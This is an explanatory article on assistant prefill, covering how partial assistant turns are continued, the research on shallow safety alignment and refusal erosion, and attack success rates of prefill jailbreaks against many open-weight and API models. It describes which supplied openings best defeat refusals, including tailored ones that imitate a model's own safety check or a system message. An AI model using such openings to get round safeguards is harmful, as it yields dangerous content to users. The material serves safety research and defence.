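# Assistant prefill: continuing a partial assistant turn through a model's API

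## What is a partial assistant turn, and how does a model continue it?

Assistant prefill is a technique in which the caller of a language model writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues from there. The caller is usually a developer's program that sends requests and receives the model's text through an API (application programming interface). Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the API for its Claude models, defines a prefill as text that the caller writes in an assistant message at the end of the conversation. That message is a partial assistant turn because it contains only the start of the model's reply.

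Developers use prefills to set the format of an answer. Researchers use them to study how a model continues text it did not write, and attackers use them to get answers the model would otherwise refuse to give. Some interfaces accept a partial turn and others reject it.

### From messages to a single sequence

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, contains 201,088 tokens, as OpenAI reports. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next. Software picks one in line with these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so that a reply builds up one token at a time. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*,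 a paper on defending models against prefill attacks, write the probability of the token at position *t* as

$$P_M(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where *M* is the model and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position *t*, those of the request and those of the reply alike. Nothing in the expression records who wrote them. If a model is to tell supplied words from its own, the clue has to lie in the text itself.

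A conversation also reaches the model as one such sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's library for running models, explains that this comes from training. Developers first train a base model to continue text from a huge corpus, then often fine-tune it on text formatted as messages. Each message has a role that names the speaker: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for directions on how the model should act. Many formats add a "tool" role for results from outside software.

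The chat template turns the list of messages into a single sequence, with special tokens to mark who is speaking. Templates differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, but Mistral's template puts markers only around the user's messages, while Zephyr's puts a speaker marker before every message. According to Hugging Face, a model performs much worse when it receives the wrong markers.

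For prefill, the marker that closes a message matters most. Meta's *Llama 4*, which describes the prompt format for the Llama 4 models, lists an end-of-turn token that the model produces when it has finished its response. The model generates this token like any other, and the software stops generating when it appears. The gpt-oss format has two tokens that stop generation, one for a finished answer and one for a request to call a tool. OpenAI tells developers to replace a finished answer's stop token with the ordinary end-of-message marker when they store the answer in the conversation history, so that every past message is properly closed.

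An ordinary request ends with a message from the user. The template then adds the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. If the software omits this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

### A JSON answer begun with a brace

An example in Anthropic's 2025 documentation shows the whole process. A developer has a short description of a smart-home device, the SmartHome Mini, and wants its name, size, price and color as a JSON object. (JSON is a plain-text data format in which an object begins and ends with curly braces.) In the sample reply without a prefill, Claude wrote an introductory sentence, then the JSON inside a code block, then a list of the same details in words and an offer of further help. A person could read this easily, but a program that expects bare JSON would fail on the first word.

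In the second version, the developer sends two messages. The first is the same request, with the user role. The second has the assistant role and contains only an opening brace.

A typical template turns these into the user marker, the text of the request, the end-of-turn marker, the assistant marker, and finally the brace. An end-of-turn marker would normally follow the assistant's text too, but the software removes it so that the model "will simply extend the final message", as Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs* puts it. The model then generates the next token after a request for JSON and an opening brace, and the likely candidates are those that start the first field. In Anthropic's example, Claude continued with the name, the size, the price and a list of two colors, then closed the brace and stopped.

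In the notation of Yang and colleagues, the reply begins at position *p* and the caller fixes its first *k* tokens, here just the brace. The first token that the model chooses freely therefore stands at position *p* + *k*, and its probability is the earlier expression with *t* set to that position:

$$P_M(y_{p+k} \mid y_{<p+k})$$

The tokens before that position are the request, the template's markers and the *k* tokens the caller supplied. The model runs exactly as before, but starts generating at a later point in the turn.

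Anthropic's API returns only the continuation, so the developer's program has to put the opening brace back before parsing the result. The API also returns an error if a prefill ends in whitespace. This is probably because many token vocabularies attach a space to the word after it, so a prefill that ends in a space gives the model a sequence that was rare in its training data.

The outcome changes if the software closes the unfinished turn. vLLM is a program that many people use to run downloadable models on their own servers. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the program by default adds the marker that opens a new assistant message and leaves the option to continue the last message off. The model then receives the request, a complete assistant message consisting of one brace, and the beginning of a second assistant message, so it starts a new reply. It may still write JSON,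 since the user asked for it, but it could just as easily open with an introductory sentence. If it does write an object, it will probably add its own opening brace. To get a true continuation, the caller has to turn on the option to continue the last message and turn off the one that adds the new marker.

Other software uses the role of the last message to decide whether to continue it. The text-generation pipeline in Hugging Face's library treats a final assistant message as a prefill unless the caller overrides it, because most models do not support two assistant messages in a row. Anthropic's 2025 API reference gave a fixed rule that if the last message has the assistant role, the response continues "immediately from the content in that message". The same two messages can therefore produce a continuation in one program and a new reply in another, so anyone who reports an experiment with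 prefills has reason to check which occurred.

Engineers who run language models also use "prefill" for the stage of inference (the running of a trained model) in which the model processes the whole prompt. The next stage, in which it generates new tokens, is called decoding. Every request goes through the prefill stage, whether or not the caller wrote any of the reply. With Anthropic's API, a caller can run this stage alone by setting the limit on new tokens to zero. The API then stores the processed prompt for later use and generates no response. If the caller supplies the opening of a reply, the model processes it in this stage with the rest of the input, so a sentence about what happens "during prefill" can refer to either meaning.

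### Four places to write

The visible answer is only part of what a model writes. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss gives each assistant message a channel: "analysis" for the model's reasoning, "commentary" for most tool calls, and "final" for the text meant for the user. In OpenAI's example, the model is asked for the sum of 2 and 2 and writes a short analysis message, then a final message with the answer, in one continuous sequence of tokens. Someone who controls the whole sequence can write text into any of these parts, but a provider's API may let callers write into only some of them.

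A prefill usually supplies the start of the answer, such as an opening brace. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used longer openings. They asked models to choose between two harmless options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and supplied about the first 25 words of an answer, cut off mid-sentence. In some trials this text supported the option the model normally preferred, and in others it supported the other option.

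A caller can also begin the reasoning that precedes the answer, which is called a thinking prefill. Wang and colleagues supplied a train of thought that favoured one option and again broke off mid-sentence, so the model had to continue reasoning before it answered. This works only if the software leaves the reasoning block open. Hugging Face explains that if a caller prefills the ordinary content of a message, the template closes that block before generation starts. The caller has to fill a separate field instead, whose name varies between model families. Some commercial models offer no such field, so for those Wang and colleagues opened a block labelled as thinking inside the visible answer. Because this only imitates a model's actual reasoning, the results may not carry over to it.

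In past-turn insertion, the caller writes a complete earlier assistant message, adds another user message, and lets the model answer that. This is possible because Anthropic's API by default keeps no memory between requests, so every request carries the full conversation, and Anthropic states that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". Wang and colleagues inserted a finished answer in favor of one kind of game, then asked for one final choice. They class this as a prefill mechanism, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's definition of a prefill because the inserted message does not come last. Unlike with a prefill, the model starts its new reply from scratch and can contradict the inserted message in its first word.

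When a caller requires a tool call, the interface itself writes the start of the assistant turn. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a weather lookup, that the model calls by writing the tool's name and inputs in a set form. Callers normally let the model choose whether to use one. If the interface allows a caller to require a tool, Anthropic says it "prefills the assistant message to force a tool to be used", and the model then writes no explanation before the call, even if the user explicitly asked for one. The caller can also choose which tool the model uses, but the model still fills in the inputs, such as the city for the weather.

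A developer can use a system prompt to request much the same results, but it works differently from all four because it is an instruction placed earlier in the sequence. If the instruction is to begin the answer with a brace, the model still has to generate the brace and may generate another token instead. A prefill at the start of the answer, in the reasoning or in a tool call fixes the first tokens of that part. An inserted past turn doesn't fix any tokens in the new reply, but it gives the model text that the assistant appears to have already said, whereas a system prompt can only request such text.

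Anthropic's current guide shows the contrast with a multiple-choice question that asks for the Latin for "ant". On Claude Opus 4.5, the prefill is the words "The answer is" and an opening bracket. The caller limits the response to one token, and the model returns the letter C. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 does not accept a prefill, so the second example uses a system prompt that asks for only the letter of the correct option. The model again answers C, but takes 32 output tokens instead of one because reasoning runs by default on Opus 5.5. The more important difference is that the second program has to find the answer's text, trim it and raise an error if it is not A, B or C. Anthropic warns that this kind of instruction "doesn't guarantee how the response starts".

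However, a prefill guarantees only its own tokens. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 continued an answer praising blockbuster games, then said that it leaned towards indie titles itself.

### Ordinary uses

Anthropic once recommended prefilling. In 2025, its documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* said that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" results when Claude was not performing as expected. The page listed three main uses: enforcing a format such as JSON or XML, skipping the preamble, and keeping the model in a role. The single brace in the SmartHome example does the first two, because an answer that has already begun as a JSON object has no room for an introduction.

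For role-play, Anthropic advised beginning the reply with the character's name in square brackets. Its example was a conversation in which Claude had played Sherlock Holmes for fifty turns, until the user sent a picture of a muddy shoe and asked what could be deduced about its owner. Without the bracketed name, Claude began by calling itself an AI assistant. With it, Claude answered as Holmes and reasoned from the color of the mud to Hampstead Heath. This is weak evidence for the technique, because Anthropic labelled the second version "with role prompting", so the prefilled name may not have been the only change, and a single pair of replies doesn't show how often the technique works. The documentation gave no success rates for any of its three uses. They matter less for the brace, because its benefit comes largely from the mechanism, which ensures that the combined answer starts with a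 brace whatever Claude writes next.

The code sample on the same page did more than control format, though Anthropic did not remark on this. The user's message asks for Claude's favorite color. The prefill has the assistant reply that it has no favorite but would pick green if it had to, and breaks off at the word "because". The model then has to write a reason for a choice the developer made.

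## Why can a few supplied words change what the model does?

In the color example, the model justified a preference that the developer had written for it. For the same reason, a model that declines a harmful request when it writes the whole reply will often answer it if the caller supplies a few words of agreement first. Part of the explanation is probability, and the rest is how developers train models to refuse.

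### The probability of a whole reply

Let *x* stand for the request and the template's markers, and number the tokens of the reply from 1 to *n*. The probability that the model writes a particular reply is the product of its probabilities for each token, given everything before that token:

$$P_M(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_M(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so one token probability near zero brings the whole product near zero. A model can therefore be very unlikely to give a harmful answer only because it is very unlikely to begin one.

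If the caller supplies the first *k* tokens, the model no longer has to produce them, and their factors drop out:

$$P_M(y_{k+1},\dots,y_n \mid x,y_{\le k})=\prod_{t=k+1}^{n}P_M(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The remaining factors don't change, so the new probability is the old one divided by the probability of the opening. A prefill therefore makes the most difference when the model would almost never have written the opening itself.

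Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model opens its reply to a harmful request with agreement in 2% of runs. After agreeing, it complies 90% of the time, and it never complies after any other opening. In ordinary use, it therefore complies in 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% of runs. When the caller supplies the agreement, the same model complies in 90% of runs, fifty times as often.

Suppose the developer trains the model to turn back to a refusal in 70% of the runs that would have ended in compliance. With the agreement supplied, the model complies in 0.90 × 0.30 = 27% of runs. In ordinary use, compliance falls from 1.8% to about 0.5%. If the developer instead trained the model to agree less often, say in 0.2% of runs, ordinary compliance would be only 0.18%. This version would look safer in a test without prefills, but it would still comply 90% of the time when someone supplied the agreement.

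The 90% in the example is an average over the ways the model itself might agree, but a caller picks one particular wording. The model could comply more or less often after that wording.

### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* for safety training that mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In the extreme case they describe, training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the rest of the answer certain once that token is there. The model would never give the answer on its own, but anyone who supplied that token would get the rest. They argued that real models have much the same weakness.

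To look for this pattern, Qi and colleagues compared two aligned models, the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the base models from which their developers had made them. They took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer to each. Then they fed each pair of models the same instruction and the same part of the harmful answer, one position at a time, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

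$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary and π stands for each model's probabilities. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ.

In both families, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training. When Qi and colleagues had the aligned models continue harmful partial answers, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to more than half as the supplied text got longer.

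They also tried the reverse, supplying the start of a refusal to base models. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, and in such text someone who has just apologized for being unable to help seldom goes on to help. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect just by teaching a model to begin with a refusal. The aligned Llama model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the instructions.

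Qi and colleagues suggest why training would stop at a reply's opening words. People writing example answers for a model to imitate do not naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for replies it generated itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, training has little chance to penalize what would follow a harmful opening.

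Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, confirmed the pattern and offered a further cause. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability two Llama base models assigned to each token of those responses. In both kinds of response, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. A base model can therefore predict most of a refusal from its beginning. Training changes a model least where its predictions are already right, so the later tokens of a refusal have little effect on it.

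Lyu and colleagues also prove a version of this. If the base model gives each token after some position a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions there (how strongly they respond to small changes in the model's parameters) is less than

$$C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

where *C* is a constant. The bound is only useful if ε is small. In open-ended text, where many wordings would do, Lyu and colleagues count a probability of about 0.5 for the exact next token as high. With ε at 0.5 the bound is simply *C*, which rules out nothing. The proof shows how shallow alignment could arise, but the measurements are the better evidence that something like it happens in real models.

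*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another account, in which early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction. It presents this as a limit of all training on sequences of tokens, whatever the method. But several results show that the choice of training matters a good deal:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with a version that proceeds in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe answers, the average suppression of unsafe tokens was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one.
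- *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and found a high divergence from the base model throughout, on safety data. Divergence records any difference, including one of style, but it stayed low on general data, which makes a mere change of style less likely.
- *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write an assessment and commit to a decision before it replied. The divergence was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision. Overwriting the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, so supplied text could still have an effect at that point.

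Shallowness is thus a common result of standard safety training, but not an inevitable one. It also appears in models newer than the 2023 and 2024 ones that Qi and colleagues tested. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that refusals also collapsed in gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4 when they supplied enough of a harmful answer. In their tests, training a model to recover from harmful openings mainly meant that it took a longer prefill to make the model fail. They counted a refusal only if a typical refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed refusals that came later or used unusual wording.

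The more serious problem with the idea of depth is that inserted text can redirect a reply even after a proper refusal has begun. Lyu and colleagues let a refusal run for a random number of tokens, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer, and had the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it gave harmful output in more than 75% of cases. A model tends to continue whatever text it is in the middle of, and the start of a reply is only the easiest place for a caller to intervene. In the invented example, the 70% chance of turning back has to hold wherever the harmful text begins.

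### What happens to the refusal signal

Next-token probabilities don't show whether a model that complies still represents the request as harmful, so researchers look at its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. If refused and accepted requests produce consistently different states, subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction, and researchers can measure how far any other state lies along it.

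Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such states from three open-weight chat models to find where a refusal arises. They compared the states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last template marker before the reply. The most informative cases were mistakes, where a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When a model accepted a harmful request, its state at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the last marker it resembled those for accepted harmless requests. The states thus reflected harm at the end of the request and the decision to refuse or accept only a few tokens later.

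The markers also affected behavior. When Zhao and colleagues removed those that follow the request, refusals of harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3. The models still refused most of the requests, so the markers strengthen the refusal signal but are not its only source.

A prefill begins directly after these markers, when the signal to refuse is already present. Yang and colleagues followed what happens to it from there. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state in the middle of the model bears on the words the model will later produce. From words such as "sorry" and "cannot" they derived directions for refusal, and from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" a direction for harmfulness. They then scored each hidden state as

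$$z=\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where *c* is the cosine similarity between the state and a direction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *c* in 500 harmless prompts and their replies. A score of zero is therefore what a harmless conversation gives on average.

Both signals weakened as the models read the supplied text. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had dropped to the level of a harmless conversation, but the harmfulness signal was still above that level and remained detectable while the models wrote their answers. Yang and colleagues call this refusal-state erosion. In attacks that failed, the refusal signal recovered more strongly after the model began writing its own text. The 70% in the invented example would correspond to this stronger recovery.

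These curves alone can't show that the fading signal causes the compliance. The lens reads out words that the model is inclined to produce, so a low refusal score may only be another sign that it is about to comply. Yang and colleagues tested this by artificially restoring the signal while the model read the prefill, and the models mostly refused again. As a control, they applied the same kind of correction in random directions, which left many attacks successful on Llama-3.1 and two Qwen models. But on Gemma-4, random corrections cut the success rate from 82.7% to 0.3%, almost the same result as the real corrections. The causal claim therefore has good support in three of the four models, but in Gemma-4 the loss of refusal is hard to distinguish from a general sensitivity to disturbance.

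Zhang and colleagues found separate evidence that information about harm survives. They cut replies off at various depths, inserted the marker that opens an assistant turn, and trained a simple classifier on the hidden states at that marker. The classifier separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. Classifiers trained on the last ordinary token of the reply did consistently worse. This is compatible with the harmfulness signal that Yang and colleagues found along the reply, because a signal can be above the harmless average and still overlap too much with the harmless range to sort individual cases.

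The inserted marker also led many models to refuse in the middle of a harmful answer. This suggests that safety also depends on whether software continues a partial turn or, as vLLM does by default, closes it and opens a new one. Opening a new turn adds another marker after the supplied words, which gives the model another chance to refuse.

### When reasoning helps a model recover

An ordinary chat model has to either refuse or answer from the first words of its reply. A model that reasons first writes a lot of text before that point, and whether it will refuse can be settled or change anywhere in that text. Whether this protects it from a prefill depends first on where the caller puts the prefill. If the prefill starts the visible answer and the template closes the reasoning block, as Hugging Face's library does, the model writes no reasoning and is in the same position as an ordinary chat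 model. Yang and colleagues switched reasoning off in their Qwen models, so their results for those models apply only to this case.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested how far a model's reasoning determines whether it complies with a request. They gave four open-weight models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, had each model write up to five separate trains of thought per request, and generated five answers from each. A grader scored every answer for compliance from 0 to 1. Fixing the train of thought removed much of the variation in scores for the same request in all four models, which would not have happened if the outcome had been settled before the reasoning began. In GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller gpt-oss model, the average standard deviation among answers from the same train of thought was only 0.003.

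Yamaguchi and colleagues next kept only the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and had the model regenerate the rest. They chose 32 requests per model where different reasoning had led to opposite outcomes, so the results describe cases in which reasoning matters most. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled gradually, so a short thinking prefill would leave such a model many sentences in which to reconsider. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning gave average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 runs each. Whoever supplies the first sentence of this model's reasoning may therefore determine the result, as with an ordinary reply.

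The difference may come from training. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules before answering, while DeepSeek documents no safety training of its own for the distilled model. But the two models differ in many other ways, and gpt-oss was among the models that refused far less often when Zhang and colleagues supplied part of a harmful answer.

Good reasoning can also fail to affect the answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier on hidden states to track the intention to refuse as several models reasoned. Many poorly aligned models recognized a harmful request and kept a strong refusal signal while they reasoned, but the signal dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The paper traces part of the drop to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. More reasoning may do little to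 help a model with this fault, since the signal drops only after the reasoning ends.

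## How often does a supplied opening defeat a model's refusals?

In the invented example, supplying the agreement raised compliance from 1.8% to 90%. Early tests on real models found similar jumps. Researchers report the results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack gets an answer that a judge counts as compliant. The judge is usually another language model, because a large test produces far more replies than a person could read.

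### Early results

Some of the first figures come from Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*. They sent 485 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that many later tests also used, to two families of open-weight chat models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. One kind of opening only agreed to help. A longer kind also began the first sentence of the answer but stopped before the requested content. For the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, one of the researchers read the replies and judged 0.4% harmful without an attack, 35.3% after agreement alone and 90.9% after the longer opening. For the Vicuna model of the same size, an automatic judge found that agreement alone raised the rate from 6.4% to 85.4%, and that the longer opening added almost nothing.

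The attack was also fast. A small language model wrote each opening in about a second, while methods that search for an effective string of tokens could take one or two hours per request.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used prefills to attack Claude models, whose API accepted them at the time. They report a 100% success rate on 50 AdvBench requests for Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (They reached the same rate on Claude 3 Sonnet without a prefill, by reusing an attack that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo.) But they combined each prefill with a hand-written prompt that also pushed the model to comply, and a prompt of this kind reached 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo by itself, so the results don't show how much the prefill contributed. GPT-4 judged the replies, and when the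 researchers read them themselves, they found that it had wrongly counted a significant number from Claude 2.1 as successful attacks.

By the end of 2024, resistance to other attacks had improved more than resistance to prefills. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (Xue, Liu et al., 2024) noted that some recent models, such as Llama 3.1, could reject every attempt with two popular attacks made through the user's message, but remained extremely vulnerable when the attacker wrote the start of the reply.

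Developers have since replaced all the models in these tests, so the results don't describe current models. Newer Claude models reject requests that end with a partial assistant turn.

### Fifty open-weight models

The broadest evidence comes from *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, February 2026), which reports tests of 23 kinds of opening on 50 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. The main request set, ClearHarm, contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, many about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

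For each request they prepared five wordings of every strategy, or 115 openings in total. An uncensored model wrote most of them. Two judge models then read the request and the tested model's continuation, but not the opening. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated how much the reply would help someone do harm from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a success. Qwen3Guard gave a yes-or-no verdict. The main figures count a reply as a success only if both judges did.

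Let *S*(*r*, *a*, *v*) be 1 if the attack on request *r* with wording *v* of strategy *a* succeeded, and 0 if it failed. With *R* for the set of requests, Struppek and colleagues report two rates:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}=\max_{a}\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\max_{v}S(r,a,v)$$

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\max_{a,v}S(r,a,v)$$

The first rate is for an attacker who uses the most effective strategy for every request and tries all five of its wordings. The second is for an attacker who tries all 115 openings and needs only one to work. For a fair baseline, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill and grouped the replies the same way. The table gives both rates in percent for some of the larger models.

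| Model | Best strategy: no prefill | Best strategy: prefill | Any strategy: no prefill | Any strategy: prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 53.6 | 96.1 | 83.2 | 99.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1 | 88.3 | 81.0 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5 | 91.1 | 67.0 | 97.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6 | 73.7 | 16.2 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8 | 91.6 | 8.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6 | 87.2 | 7.3 | 97.2 |
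| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 32.4 | 0.6 | 75.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, opening in the reasoning | 0.6 | 17.3 | 0.6 | 25.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning left empty | 14.5 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 100 |

Most of these models have similar rates with a prefill, but their baseline rates differ. Without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful reply to 83.2% of the requests at least once in 115 attempts, so a persistent attacker hardly needed one. Kimi-K2-Thinking did so for only 8.9%, so the prefill accounted for nearly all of the attack's success on that model. Of the 50 models, 13 are base models with no safety training, and each of them answered at least 70% of the requests within 115 attempts without a prefill. The evidence about refusals therefore comes from the other 37.

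The choice of requests also affects the baseline. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests on disinformation, hate, crime and other topics, DeepSeek-R1's any-strategy rate without a prefill was 21.7% instead of 83.2%. With prefills it was still 90.1%.

Larger models did not resist prefills better than smaller ones. Among the Llama 3.1 Instruct models, the any-strategy rate without a prefill fell from 93.3% at 8 billion parameters to 81.0% at 70 billion and 67.0% at 405 billion, so the larger models refused more consistently. With prefills, the three rates were 98.3%, 98.3% and 97.2%. A difference in robustness might not show when rates are this close to 100%, but the best-strategy rates were also similar, between 91.1% and 93.3%. In one family, the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the any-strategy rate rose with size, from 69.8% to 84.4%. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the architecture may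 be responsible, but did not test this.

The opening's content mattered much more than the model's size. Averaged over six large models, a general agreement to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests. Agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47.1%, and the most effective strategy, which imitated an internal system message, succeeded on 73.7%. Openings with scrambled or broken-up text mostly did badly. A test that tries only a general agreement would therefore make most of these models look far more robust than they are.

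### Generic and tailored openings for reasoning models

For reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues mainly used thinking prefills. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically wrote the harmful material in their reasoning, then often refused in the visible answer. The researchers still counted these cases as successes because they found the harmful material was usually well organized, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. The rates don't apply to a service that hides the reasoning, because its users would see only the refusal in these cases.

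This way of counting probably also explains much of DeepSeek-R1's high baseline. Its any-strategy rate dropped from 83.2% to 14.0% when the researchers closed the reasoning block and sent the plain requests again.

GPT-OSS-120B, the larger gpt-oss model, however, usually responded to an opening in its reasoning by briefly explaining why the request was not allowed and then refusing. Its any-strategy rate was 25.1%. When the reasoning was left empty and the opening was in the visible answer, the rate was 100%. Part of this increase came from removing the reasoning, which also raised the success rate of plain requests from 0.6% to 29.6%. The prefill accounts for the rest. The model's resistance thus depended heavily on being able to reason, as one would expect from Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that GPT-OSS-20B decides gradually.

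All 23 strategies were generic and did not imitate the habits of a particular model. Struppek and colleagues then wrote an opening for GPT-OSS-120B that resembled the short safety check the model normally does at the start of its reasoning, but ended by approving the request. This opening succeeded on 92.2% of the requests, compared with 17.3% for the best generic strategy in the same position. A tailored opening for Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 54.8%, compared with 32.4% for the best generic strategy. Its success rate rose to 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short.

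These results cover only two models and a few hand-made openings, so they don't show how large the advantage typically is. But the researchers did little to refine the openings, and the gap for GPT-OSS-120B is very large. The low success rates of generic openings against these two models are therefore weak evidence of how the models would fare against someone who had studied them.

### Models behind APIs

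*Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models whose interfaces accepted a prefill, using all 520 AdvBench requests. It tried a fixed opening alone, an existing attack called ReNeLLM that rewrites the user's request and places it in an invented scenario, and the two together. The table shows success rates in percent, as judged by a language model.

| Model | Fixed opening | Rewritten request | Both |
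|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0 | 89.6 | 95.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7 | 76.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 36.5 | 72.9 | 87.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1 | 37.7 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0 | 63.7 | 74.4 |

The second and third columns show how much the opening added, but the first can't, because the main results compare the prefill with other attacks rather than with plain requests. Adding the same fixed opening to the rewritten request nearly doubled the success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the opening alone had worked on only about one request in eight. A prefill that rarely works alone can therefore still strengthen another attack. Openings that software revises after each failure generally succeed more often than fixed ones, but in this test their success rate was only 12.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with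 99.6% on DeepSeek V3.

The 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far below the 100% that Andriushchenko and colleagues report. The two teams used different request sets and judges, and perhaps different versions of the model. But the hand-written prompt that Andriushchenko's team used with its prefills probably accounts for much of the gap.

A filter outside the model may also explain the low Claude rates. Li and colleagues noticed that Claude's replies to the revised openings often broke off after a few words, and they suspected that separate software was detecting harmful content and ending the replies. If so, the rates partly reflect that software rather than the model's own tendency to refuse. The tests on open-weight models avoid this ambiguity because the researchers ran those models themselves, without such filters.

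The security company Trend Micro published a broader but less well documented test in April 2026. *Sockpuppeting: How a Single Line Can Bypass LLM Safety Guardrails* (Kien Do, 2026) describes tests of 11 models, though its results table lists ten. Each model received 420 attempts to make it write malicious code or reveal its system prompt. The attempts succeeded 66 times against Gemini 2.5 Flash (15.7%) and 35 times against Claude 4 Sonnet (8.3%). The success rates for the other models that accepted the prefill were 3.3% for Qwen3-32B, 3.1% for Gemma 3 4B, 1.4% for GPT-4o, 0.7% for Qwen3-30B-Instruct and 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

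Three more models have a rate of zero because the service rejected the request before the model received it. One was DeepSeek-R1 on AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. When Struppek and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 themselves, they obtained a harmful reply for 99.4% of their requests.

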